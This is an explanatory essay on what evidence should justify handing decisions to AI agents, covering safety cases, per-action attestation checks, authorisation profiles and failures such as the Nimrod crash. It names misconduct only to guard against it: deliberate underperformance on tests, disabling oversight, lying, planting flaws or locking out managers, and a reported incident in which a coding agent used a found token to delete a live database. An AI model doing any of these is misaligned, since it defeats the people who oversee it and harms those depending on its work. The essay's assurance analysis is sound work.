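# Assurance standards for handing control to AI agents in government and large organisations: what evidence would justify it

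## What is handed over, and what assurance means

Assurance means justified confidence that a system will behave acceptably in actual use, and also the work that produces that confidence. Aviation and nuclear energy have formal assurance regimes. Governments and large organisations now need some equivalent for AI agents, which are software that can make decisions and act on them while people approve few or none of its individual actions.

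*Governing with agentic AI*, a September 2026 paper by a working group of government officials at the OECD (an intergovernmental body whose members are mostly rich democracies), describes governments moving from AI tools that support decisions to systems that act. A person still sets the goal and the boundaries but no longer directs each step. The officials expect real value from this, but they think capabilities are developing faster than the governance that should keep such systems safe. The evidence an agency or company should have before it lets an agent act depends a good deal on what it is handing over.

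### The agent and its authority

An AI agent is an AI model with tools and memory that pursues a goal over many steps and acts on other systems. The model does the interpreting and reasoning. The tools are programs the model can call, such as a database search or a payment system, and the memory carries information from one step or session to the next. Published definitions vary slightly. The OECD, in a February 2026 paper quoted by the research institute Inria (2026), uses "agentic AI" only for several agents working together. The Australian Government includes permissions and constraints in its definition of a single agent. This is useful because an agent that can read a payment file and an agent that can change it may run on the same model.

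*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between the model, the agent and the deployed system. The agent is the model plus its tools, memory and control software. The deployed system also includes other agents, the human operators and the organisation around them. A test of the model alone leaves out most of the deployed system.

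Suppose that a national agency uses an AI agent to decide 2 million benefit claims a year, about 8,000 every working day, and to issue or stop payments. This benefits agent reads each application, looks up the claimant's earnings in other agencies' records, writes to the claimant for any missing papers, applies the eligibility rules, records a decision and sends an instruction to the payment system. If it gets one claim in a thousand wrong, 2,000 claimants a year receive too much, too little or nothing. An overpayment costs public money, while a payment stopped by mistake can leave someone unable to pay the rent.

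The agency could give this agent very different amounts of authority:

| What the agent does | What the caseworker does |
|---|---|
| Drafts: gathers the records and prepares a summary and a letter | Decides the claim |
| Recommends: proposes to grant or refuse, with reasons | Approves or rejects each proposal |
| Acts unless stopped: its decision takes effect after, say, two days | Steps in where something looks wrong |
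| Acts alone: pays, refuses or stops payment at once | Reads logs and checks samples afterwards |

A handover, which many sources call a "handoff", means giving an AI agent authority to decide or act without a person approving each decision or action. In the table, it begins where the agent acts unless a person stops it. Handover is attractive because checking every recommendation takes so much staff time. If a caseworker needs ten minutes to check one, checking 2 million takes about 333,000 hours, or a full working year for some 200 people.

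Researchers have long made scales like this. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remote control of undersea vehicles. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) has five levels, each named after the role left to the person: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The levels on different scales don't match exactly. In the five-level scale, an "approver" hears from the agent only when it fails or reaches a risky step, so an agent at this level already does most of its work alone.

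An agent's authority can also vary by type of case, which a single rung doesn't show. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) observes that institutions already delegate by approving rules instead of individual acts, and proposes the same for agents. An agent would act inside a defined envelope, ask at its boundary, and escalate or abstain outside it. For the benefits agent, a renewal with unchanged income might fall inside the envelope, a renewal with a missing tax record at the boundary, and a suspected fraud outside.

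Accounts differ on what passes to the agent along with the task. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), at Google DeepMind, include the transfer of responsibility and accountability in their account of delegation. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* leaves accountability with a designated human owner even when the agent acts by itself. The Canadian rule seems the safer default for a public agency, because a claimant cannot bring a case against software before a tribunal.

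An agent's authority can also grow without anyone deciding that it should. In one of the Canadian guide's illustrative cases, an agent sorts service requests and drafts replies. Its designers meant it only to draft, but in some ticketing systems a reply can automatically mark the request as resolved, so the software permits more than the agent's label suggests. During a surge of work, the agent begins closing cases that nobody has finished. The guide also warns that staff under pressure of work may come to treat a recommendation as the decision.

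There is some evidence that people reduce their oversight in this way. Anthropic, an AI company, studied how people use its coding agent, Claude Code. According to Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion*, users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*. Many of them may therefore have moved from checking every step to watching for trouble, rather than become careless. Caseworkers with a queue of strangers' claims may not keep watching as closely as programmers watch their own projects.

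### Handing over trust and handing over decisions

*Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* restates a distinction that the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo drew in March 2026 between handing over trust and handing over decisions. An organisation hands over trust when it puts an AI in a position to do serious harm and relies on it not to. It hands over decisions when the AI makes the choices, whether openly or because the person who formally approves them goes along with the AI. The discussion around this distinction mostly concerns AI systems that run whole companies or governments, but it also applies to a single office.

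An organisation can place trust in an AI agent even when people make every decision. Suppose caseworkers decide all benefit claims, and an AI agent maintains the software that calculates the payments. Officials choose each change to the software, but nobody reads all of the code, so the agent could plant a flaw that diverts money and the staff would probably miss it. A company takes the same kind of risk when an agent administers its user accounts and backups, because the agent could lock out all the managers who give it orders.

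An organisation can let an AI make decisions while trusting it much less. The benefits agent might decide renewals by itself under a daily spending cap. Each action would go into a log that the agent cannot alter, and staff would have a week to correct any payment. A run of bad decisions would then lose a limited amount of money, and the agency could take the work back. Similarly, a retailer might let an agent choose how much stock to reorder each night within a budget, with a manager able to cancel the orders in the morning.

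Handing over trust and handing over decisions call for different evidence. An organisation that hands over trust needs to know what the agent would do if it had an opportunity to cause harm, and whether an outsider could make it cause harm. An organisation that hands over decisions needs to know whether the agent's choices are good, including in cases where people disagree about what a good choice is. An honest and obedient agent could still weigh hardship against the risk of fraud in a way that no legislature intended. Giving the benefits agent full authority requires both kinds of evidence, because it would make the choice and also control the payment.

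*How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, by the AI safety group Redwood Research, treats loss of control and reliance on an AI each as a matter of degree. An organisation can defer fully to an AI on some tasks and keep control of others. The paper is about a far more extreme case, in which people leave the management of AI risk itself to AI systems, but the point also holds for an agency choosing which types of claim to hand over.

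Handing over decisions seems less alarming if people can take them back, but that ability needs its own evidence. *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* argues against dismantling human decision-making institutions because the AIs might later hand decisions back. A reader's comment on the essay adds that an institution can stay intact on paper while its people lose the competence to resume the work. The Government of Canada has the same concern on a smaller scale and advises having human experts do the agent's tasks by hand from time to time. An agency that had let most of its caseworkers go could still switch off the benefits agent, but it would have few people able to decide the 8,000 claims arriving every working day.

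### Claims, evidence and argument

Policy documents often use "assurance" to mean an activity. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* describes it as ways to measure, evaluate and communicate how trustworthy AI systems are. The glossary of *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists evaluation, audit, conformance testing and red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a system fail). Safety engineers use the word mainly for the result. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) uses the definition "grounds for justified confidence" in a claim. Even extensive testing and auditing may not produce that confidence.

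ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), the international standard for this vocabulary, has three essential concepts, which are claims and the argument and evidence that support them. A claim is a true-or-false statement that sets limits on some property of the system and on the uncertainty about that property. For example, "The agent wrongly refuses or stops payment in fewer than one case in a thousand, with 95% confidence" is a claim, but "The agent is safe and fair" is too vague to be one. Evidence consists of observations of the system that bear on the claim. The argument is the reasoning for why evidence gathered under particular conditions supports a claim about the system in use.

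Suppose the agency tests the agent on 10,000 old cases whose correct outcomes it has already settled, and the agent wrongly refuses or stops payment in four. If next year's cases resembled the old ones, four errors would be just few enough to support the claim above. The argument must therefore include reasons to think that the old cases are representative, that the version in service is the one that was tested, and that the agent behaves the same way when its decisions affect real payments. Any of these assumptions could be wrong. For example, the old files may have been complete, whereas in service the agent chooses which records to look up. Its memory of last month's cases may also change how it handles this month's.

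Richard and colleagues describe what happens when one of the three parts is missing. Claims without evidence create unfounded confidence. When evidence is gathered without claims, testing is unfocused and satisfies a procedure without informing any judgement. Claims and evidence without a sound argument produce only the appearance of assurance, and Richard and colleagues think agents make this last failure more likely. They reviewed 240 documented testing practices, mostly from US, UK and NATO military sources, and concluded that the properties of agents weaken the assumptions behind the arguments that connect evidence to claims. They inferred this from documents and did not test agents, so the finding concerns testing methods and does not measure how often agents fail.

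They also distinguish three jobs that organisations tend to treat as one. Testing generates data about behaviour under stated conditions, such as the four errors in 10,000 cases in the example. Evaluation judges the data against stated criteria, and here an evaluator might ask whether all four errors fell on disabled claimants. Whoever decides whether to put the system into service, typically someone outside the test organisation, weighs that judgement alongside need, cost and schedule. A minister with a six-month backlog might reasonably accept an agent that narrowly missed its target, or reject one that met it.

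### A question precise enough to answer

The question "Should AI decide benefit claims?" is too vague for any evidence to settle. In *Lost in Definition*, the think tank CSIS recommends that the US government classify agentic systems by where they sit in a workflow, what authority they exercise and who is accountable. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which deals with robots, lists more details to include in the main claim of an assurance case, including the model version, tasks, tools, operating conditions, authority structure and acceptable risk. For a handover, four things must be specified before anyone collects evidence.

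The evidence needed depends first on the task and then on the agent's authority. Renewing a housing payment for someone whose income has not changed is a different job from judging a first disability claim, so evidence about one transfers poorly to the other. An agent that can only reduce a payment requires less evidence than one that can end it.

Assurance evidence goes out of date. The Government of Canada tells departments to reassess risks when an agent's tools, data sources, permissions or scope change, or when the law changes. Richard and colleagues add that an agent with lasting memory is no longer the same system that was tested a week earlier, even if nobody has declared a change. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) says the assurance argument should track the authority an organisation has delegated, so evidence for an agent that recommends actions does not carry over when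 the same agent starts to take them.

The last item is the alternative to handing over this control. Caseworkers also make mistakes, and claimants have to wait for their decisions. An agent that makes one error in a thousand decisions would be a large improvement if caseworkers make ten times as many errors, but a poor result if they make half as many. The alternative might also be the same agent with less authority, or older software that applies fixed rules.

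An evaluator could start work on a question like this one, which uses invented figures: may version 3 of the benefits agent renew unchanged housing claims of up to $1,000 a month without approval, for six months, given that caseworkers get four in a thousand of them wrong and take three weeks?

### Five positions

People who would accept that wording still disagree about what should count as a sufficient answer. Five positions recur:

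- Nobody should hand over authority until there is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting.
- The check belongs on each consequential action, whose preconditions someone independent of the agent should establish before it takes effect, as *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) proposes.
- An agent should start with little authority and gain or lose it according to its record in service, along the lines of the policy that *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) tests in simulation.
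- Delay also harms people, so the standard of evidence should take account of what the existing process costs them.
- Organisations should keep some decisions in human hands however good the agent's evidence is, a boundary that Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, begins to draw from administrative law.

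## The view that a documented safety argument must come first

On one view, whoever wants to give an AI agent authority must first show that it is safe to do so. An agency that wanted to let an AI agent stop benefit payments would have to write down why this was safe enough, produce the evidence and convince someone outside the project. Until then, caseworkers would keep making these decisions. This kind of structured argument is called a safety case. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) write that the reader of a safety case assumes the system is unsafe until a convincing argument shows otherwise.

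The best reason to put the burden of proof on the agency is that if critics had to prove an agent dangerous, an agency that tested very little would know of very few problems, and its ignorance would count in the agent's favour. The agency and its vendor also have the logs, the test systems and the money, while a claimant has only a letter about a stopped payment. Errors can also spread further with an agent. A careless caseworker spoils some of the decisions made at one desk, but a single fault in the agent could affect all 8,000 of a day's claims before anyone notices.

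A safety case is also more demanding than a checklist. Buhl and colleagues stress that developers must argue that the risk is acceptable, not just show that they followed a standard or used the latest testing methods.

### Origins in nuclear regulation

In 1957 a plutonium-producing reactor at Windscale, in north-west England, caught fire. The accident led to Britain's first Nuclear Installations Act and a nuclear inspectorate, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *UK celebrates 40 years of regulation*. The British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965 (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, 2025). Regulators set goals, and operators had to decide how to meet them and justify their approach. The reasoning was that operators know their own plant best, and that detailed rules fall behind when technology changes quickly. Both points seem to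 apply to AI agents at least as well as to reactors.

Other British industries followed, usually after a disaster. Offshore oil and gas adopted safety cases after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, and the railways after the King's Cross fire and the Clapham rail crash. High-rise housing is the latest to adopt them, after the Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people in 2017. Nuclear sites must still have an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety, and review it periodically, under licence conditions enforced by ONR, the British nuclear regulator.

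Most writers on AI borrow their definition of a safety case from the UK Ministry of Defence. ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), part of the ministry's online safety guidance, takes the definition from Defence Standard 00-056, under which the argument and evidence must make a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" for safety in a particular use and environment. The ministry expects work on the case to start when a project is still a concept and to continue once the equipment is in service, with data on how often safety-related events occur. The case must also show that the safety requirements were the right ones. For a simple system with little risk, a few pages may be enough.

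### Building one for the benefits agent

Take again the proposal that the agent renew unchanged housing claims of up to $1,000 a month for six months, a job that caseworkers get wrong four times in a thousand. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sets out a procedure that starts by defining the whole system, including people and ordinary software, and then specifies which outcomes would be unacceptable. The agency decides that it could not accept an agent less accurate than its caseworkers, or a fault that ran for days. Its top claim is therefore that the agent will get fewer than four in a thousand renewals wrong, and that staff will stop any fault before it affects more than one day's payments.

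Nobody can test a claim that broad directly, so the agency breaks it into smaller ones:

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Recorded doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The agent decides ordinary renewals correctly | 10,000 past renewals with known correct outcomes, then two months in which the agent decides in parallel but only the caseworkers' decisions take effect | Two summer months may miss changes that come with the school year |
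| It notices when a claim has changed, and passes it to a caseworker | 1,000 files in which testers hid a change of income, rent or household | Testers hide only the changes they can think of |
| Neither the agent nor an outsider can get round its limits | The payment software rejects any instruction above $1,000, and a hired team spends a month trying to defeat it | A real attacker may be more capable than the team |
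| Staff can spot a fault and stop the agent within a day | Daily checks of a random sample, and drills in which staff switch the agent off | The sample may be too small to reveal a fault that affects few claims |

The argument connects these rows to the top claim. Here, it would be that any unacceptable outcome must come through one of the four gaps, so closing all four is enough. The agency also writes down the argument's assumptions, which are that the vendor will not change the model during the six months, that the landlords' records will stay as reliable as they are now, and that the rules on housing payments will not change.

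Safety engineers call the recorded doubts "defeaters". *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) defines them as reasons that challenge a claim, and describes eliminative argumentation, a method that builds confidence by removing them one at a time. The agency could remove the doubt about the school year by running the parallel trial through September, but the doubt about attackers will probably never go away entirely. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) recommends giving the decision maker the level of confidence behind a claim and the main remaining doubts. That seems right, since the word "safe" alone would hide the difference between these two doubts.

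Clymer and colleagues' last step is to look for harm that arises only when parts of the system interact. Suppose the agency also runs a fraud-detection program that treats a gap in payments as suspicious, and the benefits agent holds back any payment under suspicion. Each may pass its own tests, but together they could turn one late rent record into a fraud investigation.

Someone independent then challenges the whole argument. A good challenger might notice that the table doesn't cover errors that repeatedly affect the same people. Perhaps claimants whose names are spelled differently in two databases have an error rate of one in twenty, while the overall rate stays well under four in a thousand. The agency could fix the name matching and test again, or leave those claimants with caseworkers and ask for a smaller handover.

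### Four kinds of argument

Clymer and colleagues sorted the arguments a developer might use into four categories. They had catastrophes in mind, meaning thousands of deaths or billions of dollars of damage, but the categories are useful for smaller harms too.

An inability argument is the claim that the AI could not cause the harm in any realistic setting, even without restrictions. Testers list the ways it might do so, design simpler tasks that any of those ways would require, train the model on those tasks, and show that it still fails. This was the main argument available in 2024, when AISI, the UK government's AI security institute, wrote that existing models lacked the capabilities for certain severe risks, such as irreversible loss of human control, so capability tests were enough.

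That argument is getting weaker, partly because models have become much more capable. It also depends on the model trying its best, and a model that underperforms on purpose would look incapable and therefore safe. The more basic problem for an agency is that handing over control itself gives the agent the ability to cause harm. An agent with authority to stop rent payments can stop the wrong ones, whatever its results on capability tests.

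A control argument is a case that safeguards will prevent an AI from doing harm, even if it might do harm when left free. The evaluator assumes that the model is looking for a way to cause damage, and a team of attackers tries to beat the safeguards on its behalf. This kind of argument can be made in 2026, and for the benefits agent much of it rests on familiar safeguards such as payment limits, logs that the agent can't alter and a delay before money moves. But it works best against large or unusual harms. Wrongly refusing a $700 payment wouldn't breach any sensible limit, and the payment system couldn't distinguish it from a correct refusal.

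For mistakes like that, the agency needs an argument from trustworthiness, which holds that the agent reliably behaves as intended even though it could do harm. The agency can measure the agent's ordinary accuracy. It is harder to show that the agent will behave as intended on inputs too rare to turn up in testing or in conditions that differ from the tests, and that it isn't behaving well only until it has a better opportunity to misbehave. Clymer and colleagues thought in 2024 that ruling out this last possibility would probably take fundamental advances in research. An agency can make a partial argument from trustworthiness for simple renewals, where a mistake is easy to recognise and reverse, but its argument would be much weaker for disputed disability claims.

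The remaining kind is deference, in which credible AI advisers vouch for the system. Agencies can already have a second model reread the agent's refusals, and it may well catch some errors. But the adviser has to be at least as reliable as human experts, and somebody has to show that it is trustworthy, which is also the hardest thing to show about the original system. Two models trained on similar data may also miss the same errors.

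Clymer and colleagues expected developers to rely on these arguments in roughly the order given here as AI advanced. They rated sixteen example arguments on how soon developers could use them, how much confidence they could give and whether they would hold for very powerful systems, and none got full marks on all three. A realistic safety case for an agent in 2026 would mostly combine control measures against large harms with measurements of the agent's accuracy to address small ones.

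### Fixing the pass mark before the test

Some supporters of this view would accept less than a full safety case in the meantime. Pistillo and Stix (2025) made such a proposal to the US Department of War and the intelligence agencies in *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security*. They work at Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals that the developer or user did not intend.

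Pistillo and Stix want agencies to run two sorts of test. The first looks for scheming, including attempts to disable oversight, sabotage a task, gain access to forbidden tools, lie, or deliberately do badly in a test. The second checks whether the safeguards, which serve as a backup, would contain a model that schemes without anyone noticing. Pistillo and Stix admit that no test they know of can show that a model is reliable, and compare the first sort to a background check, which can only turn up reasons for distrust.

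The tests would start in a controlled environment. Models that did well would move on to realistic conditions, beginning with low-stakes work such as automating documents, with few permissions and no classified information. If a monitor flagged something suspicious there, testers could save the situation and rerun it thousands of times in the controlled environment to see what the model might have done next.

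The most useful part of the memorandum for a civilian agency is the step before any of this, in which the agency writes down the failure rates it will accept, the number of tests, and the time, access and resources that testers will have. Afterwards it compares the results with what it wrote. This makes it harder for an official with a launch date to decide that a bad result was acceptable all along. The acceptable rates should depend on the circumstances, because a model that lies after testers have pushed it hard towards a bad goal is less worrying than one that lies unprompted. For some uses, such as warfare, the acceptable rate might be zero.

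Pistillo and Stix don't say what the rates should be for any particular use. They think the science is not close to giving a precise threshold for scheming, and recommend a range that rules out what is clearly intolerable. This leaves room for disagreement about the middle of the range, where most of the hard decisions will probably fall. They suggest that an agency could put the expected results into the contract for a prototype, and refuse to award the production contract if the model fell short. Agencies might later ask for prototype safety cases in such contracts as well.

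### Nimrod

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had reached a very hot pipe, most likely after overflowing during refuelling in the air. The manufacturer and the Ministry of Defence had finished the aircraft's safety case the year before.

Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer, investigated for the government and reported his findings in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). The safety case had taken nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to extracts in *Normalisation of deviance* (London Review of Books). In the Review's executive summary, Haddon-Cave found that the manufacturer, BAE Systems, had left 40% of the hazards open and 30% unclassified, and had given the ministry's team the misleading impression that the job was complete. The ministry's team did not read the reports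 carefully, and later classed the fire hazard, one of those left open, as tolerable. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed off the work without reading any of the reports.

The people involved had mostly assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as a form to fill in.

Haddon-Cave thought the problems went well beyond the Nimrod. In a 2017 speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, he listed twelve common faults of military safety cases. Consultants padded them, often to justify their fees. Trivial hazards got as much attention as catastrophic ones. The engineers and crews who knew the Nimrod best had no part in its safety case, and very few had heard of it. Perhaps worst of all, the people writing safety cases set out to argue that the equipment was safe when they should have been looking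 for reasons it might not be.

The benefits agency could do the same. The minister might already have announced the launch date when the vendor, who gets paid at launch, writes a 300-page safety argument. The caseworkers might never see it, even though they know that one county's rent records are always three months out of date.

Yet Haddon-Cave still called safety cases invaluable in the 2017 speech. He had found that a competent one would have identified the fire hazard and prevented the loss of the aircraft. He wanted the armed services to write their own safety cases, keep them short and give front-line staff a major role. He also wanted them renamed "Risk Cases" so that nobody would begin by assuming safety. He endorsed advice from John McDermid and Tim Kelly of the University of York, who thought a case should argue that the risks are under control rather than that the system is safe.

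Clymer and colleagues take the idea of a risk case further. They propose that outside experts write one against the system and that evaluators weigh it alongside the developer's safety case, as if the AI were on trial. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that Haddon-Cave meant risk cases to replace safety cases, not to accompany them, and that the Ministry of Defence considered the idea and rejected it. *MASSC Issue 3*, a later manual for British military aircraft, still uses the term "safety case". But their objection is about the idea's history. It is no reason to think that a well-paid opponent would find fewer faults, and the Nimrod would have benefited from one.

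The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt makes a related criticism. He thinks safety cases have bad effects on the thinking of the people who write them, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case involves collecting evidence about risk throughout development, and that the criticism applies to documents written at the end to confirm a decision. This only partly answers Greenblatt, because an author whose employer wants to launch will feel pressure to conclude that the system is safe, however early the work starts.

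Habli and colleagues, who are among the leading advocates of safety cases, acknowledge that there is no robust evidence of how well the method works as a form of regulation, and that industries have adopted it because it looks sensible. Buhl and colleagues add that practitioners mostly believe in the method, and that such evidence is hard to get when accidents are rare.

### Whether AI evidence is strong enough

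Even an honest and well-written safety case could fail because the evidence about AI is too weak. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) explain why methods from aviation and nuclear power don't carry over easily. Engineers design an aircraft control system to a specification, and it gives the same output for the same input, whereas developers find out what an AI model can do only after training it. The model's behaviour may also change with the wording of a request. Evaluators often have no agreed correct answers to test it against, so they compare it with people whose performance nobody has certified. The vendor may also update the model without telling the agency whose evidence depends on it.

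Giving an agent more authority makes this worse. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that verification gets harder as agents become more autonomous and general. The method in *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) allows no transfer of evidence between deployments, so a good record in one country's benefits office would not count as evidence in another's. That seems too strict as a general rule, but it's a sensible default when the records, the claimants and the law all differ.

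AI companies have found it hard to say what a convincing case would look like. Anthropic promised that once its models could fully automate the work of a junior researcher, it would make an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risks from models with misaligned goals to acceptable levels. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave the company 10% on this point, because its policy didn't explain in any detail how it would make that case and included no example.

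Feakins and colleagues think part of the problem is where AI researchers look for evidence. In most safety cases for advanced AI, the argument is that a finished model is safe to release because testers found nothing seriously wrong with it. They argue that no other safety-critical industry would accept this. Test flights matter, but an aircraft is safe mainly because of engineering decisions made years earlier. They want safety cases to cover a system's whole life, from the choice of training data to its retirement. Their worked example takes two hazards, a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims and a model that could help someone make weapons of mass destruction, and lists controls for each during development, at deployment and afterwards. The example draws its evidence from published research rather than from one real product, so it shows how such a case would fit together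 but not that one could succeed.

This remedy also suits developers better than their customers. A benefits agency can't see how its vendor chose the training data unless the contract gives it that right, and most of the decisions Feakins and colleagues care about will have been made before the agency places its order.

Habli and colleagues' answer is more useful to an agency. They argue that a general-purpose model does no harm by itself, and that harm depends on the software around it, the people who use it and the setting. They therefore say the safety case should cover all of these, with the argument about the model as one part. The benefits agency can't prove much about how the model works internally, but it can show that the payment software rejects large payments, that claimants get two weeks' notice before any money stops, and that somebody answers the phone when they call. These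 controls and the kinds of evidence for them are long established. The controls help less as the agent gains the power to act quickly and irreversibly, and organisations usually hand over control to give it that power.

Where doubts remain, the Ministry of Defence's guidance lets a project go ahead with "caveats", or limits on use, provided that the responsible official considers how to enforce them and whether several limits might interact badly. So weak evidence doesn't always mean refusal. The agency might get approval for housing renewals but not for disability claims. Caseworkers would then keep handling the disability claims, with whatever backlog they have, until the agency could make a better case.

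## The view that each action should be checked, not the agent

The hardest part of the benefits agency's safety case was the evidence about how the model would behave in untested situations. Some people think organisations can largely do without that evidence. They would let an agent plan and reason freely, but it couldn't make a large payment or delete a database until other parties had confirmed that the conditions for doing so were met.

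In *Governing Actions, Not Agents*, Jakob Salfeld-Nebgen bases the case for checking actions on how institutions have long treated powerful people. A doctor's prescription for a controlled drug needs a verified patient record, a check for dangerous interactions with other drugs and a valid registration with the US Drug Enforcement Administration, each from a different source. Nobody has to follow the doctor's reasoning. Similarly, a company may require two signatures on a large payment.

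Salfeld-Nebgen also thinks that software that monitors an agent misses the facts that matter most. A monitor can check that the agent called the right payment tool with a plausible amount, but not whether the goods arrived, because that fact is in the warehouse's records.

Institutions do, however, examine doctors' reasoning, in medical school and in licensing exams, and appeal courts review judges' reasoning. Even the drug registration is partly a check on the person. Institutions have usually added checks on individual acts to checks on the people who perform them, so the precedent supports combining the two more than dropping one.

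### A supplier payment, step by step

Suppose an AI agent handles a manufacturer's bills, and a supplier sends an invoice for $480,000. In an ordinary setup, the agent would have its own access to the payment system and could pay at once. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* (2026) warns against giving one agent access to email, purchasing and payments, because a single identity then has powers that finance departments spent decades separating.

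Under Salfeld-Nebgen's scheme the agent can't pay anyone. It collects evidence and takes it to a program called the governance hub, which controls the payment system.

The agent first declares that it intends to pay $480,000 to a particular account for a particular invoice. The hub replies with a random identifier for this payment and a list of the confirmations it needs. The hub should also fix the amount and the account at this point, or the agent could gather evidence for one payment and then make a different one.

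The next step is to collect attestations, which are signed statements that a condition holds. The purchasing system confirms that the company ordered the parts at this price, the warehouse confirms that they arrived, and the ledger confirms that nobody has already paid the invoice. A treasury employee confirms the account by phoning the supplier on a number the company already had. All four attesters sign with digital keys that the agent doesn't have, so it can pass on their statements but can't forge them.

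Every statement includes the payment's identifier, so the agent can't reuse last month's warehouse receipt for this payment. Each statement also has an expiry time. The ledger's answer might be valid for five minutes, since another payment run could settle the invoice, while the phone call might be valid for a day. Expiry times reduce the risk of acting on outdated information but don't remove it, because something could still change before a statement expires.

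The hub then checks that the signatures are genuine, that the identifiers match and that no statement is missing or out of date. If these checks pass, it applies a rule the company wrote in advance, for example that the payment must not exceed the order. The same facts always give the same answer, and the hub refuses the action by default.

If the answer is yes, the hub makes the payment itself or gives the agent a permission limited to this payment. It records the decision and the evidence in a log where each entry contains a cryptographic fingerprint of what came before. Altering an old entry would make the later ones stop matching, and an outside auditor could rerun the whole decision. The hub also issues a receipt, which the company can require before a later action, such as closing the purchase order.

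Agents sometimes come up with actions that nobody planned for. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) describes a similar system that refuses any type of action missing from its catalogue and records the attempt, so that staff can decide whether to add that type. The system also checks at every request whether someone has switched the agent off.

Most of the scheme's components are decades old, which counts in its favour. Salfeld-Nebgen has published a working demonstration, with examples from software deployment and prescribing, but no trial showing how many of an agent's mistakes the scheme would stop.

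### The World Economic Forum's profile

The hub checks only the actions that somebody has told it to check. Salfeld-Nebgen leaves the choice of actions to each organisation, and calls it the main open problem. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), written with the consultancy Capgemini, offers a way to make and record that choice. Its Agent Capability and Authorization Profile is a document that authorises one agent system to do one job, so the manufacturer would need a second profile if it wanted the same agent to run the payroll. The profile has seven sections, which the manufacturer might fill in like this:

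| Section | Possible entry for the payment agent |
|---|---|
| A. Identity and scope | Pays invoices from approved suppliers but doesn't choose suppliers; the head of accounts owns the deployment |
| B. Operating context | The invoice inbox, the ledger and the payment system, in two countries |
| C. Authority and consequential events | May match invoices to orders freely; may pay only after the four confirmations; may never change a supplier's bank details |
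| D. Controls and enforcement | The payment system accepts instructions only from the hub |
| E. Evaluation evidence and promotion gates | Results on 5,000 past invoices, and the results it would need before handling larger ones |
| F. Monitoring, incidents and change log | Wrong payments, near misses and every change of model |
| G. Sign-offs and re-authorisation | Who approved the agent, when the next review is due and what would trigger an earlier one |

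Section C is closest to Salfeld-Nebgen's idea. It sorts actions into permitted, conditional and prohibited. For any action with serious consequences, it records why the action matters, whether staff can reverse it, what check comes before it, who approves it and where disputes go. The check can be a person or a fixed software rule. Section D must name a technical control for every limit in section C, so instructing the agent to stay within the limits isn't enough.

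The draft profile needs approval from two people: the deployment owner, who answers for the agent's results, and the risk owner, who accepts the risk on the organisation's behalf. Both must approve it again before the agent goes live, along with security or compliance staff if the level of risk requires it.

The agent starts with as few permissions as possible. The organisation can cap its spending or the rate at which it acts, and staff must have tested that they can pause it, withdraw its access and undo its work. If it calls on a second agent, the second can use only the permissions that both of them have. Otherwise the first could get around its limits by asking a more powerful agent for help.

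The profile also requires test results and monitoring, so it is a compromise between checking actions and checking the agent. It is based on workshops and interviews with practitioners. The World Economic Forum presents it as an early contribution and gives no figures on whether organisations that use it have fewer accidents. Its most obvious weakness is that a company can list only the permissions it knows about.

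### A database deleted in nine seconds

On 24 April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a task in the company's test environment. PocketOS didn't know about one of the permissions it had given the agent.

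PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described what happened in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent had a problem with its login details and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. To do this, it used an access token it found in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but it also allowed the deletion of storage at Railway, the company's cloud provider. The deletion took nine seconds. The next morning, people arrived to collect cars and the rental firms had no record of who they were. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment records and emails.

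Railway later recovered the data, and Tom's Hardware quotes Crane's announcement of this on 27 April. Crane wrote that Railway's customers could not limit what a token could do. Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab replied in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that narrower tokens existed, but admitted that the process for creating tokens made the broadest kind the easiest to get.

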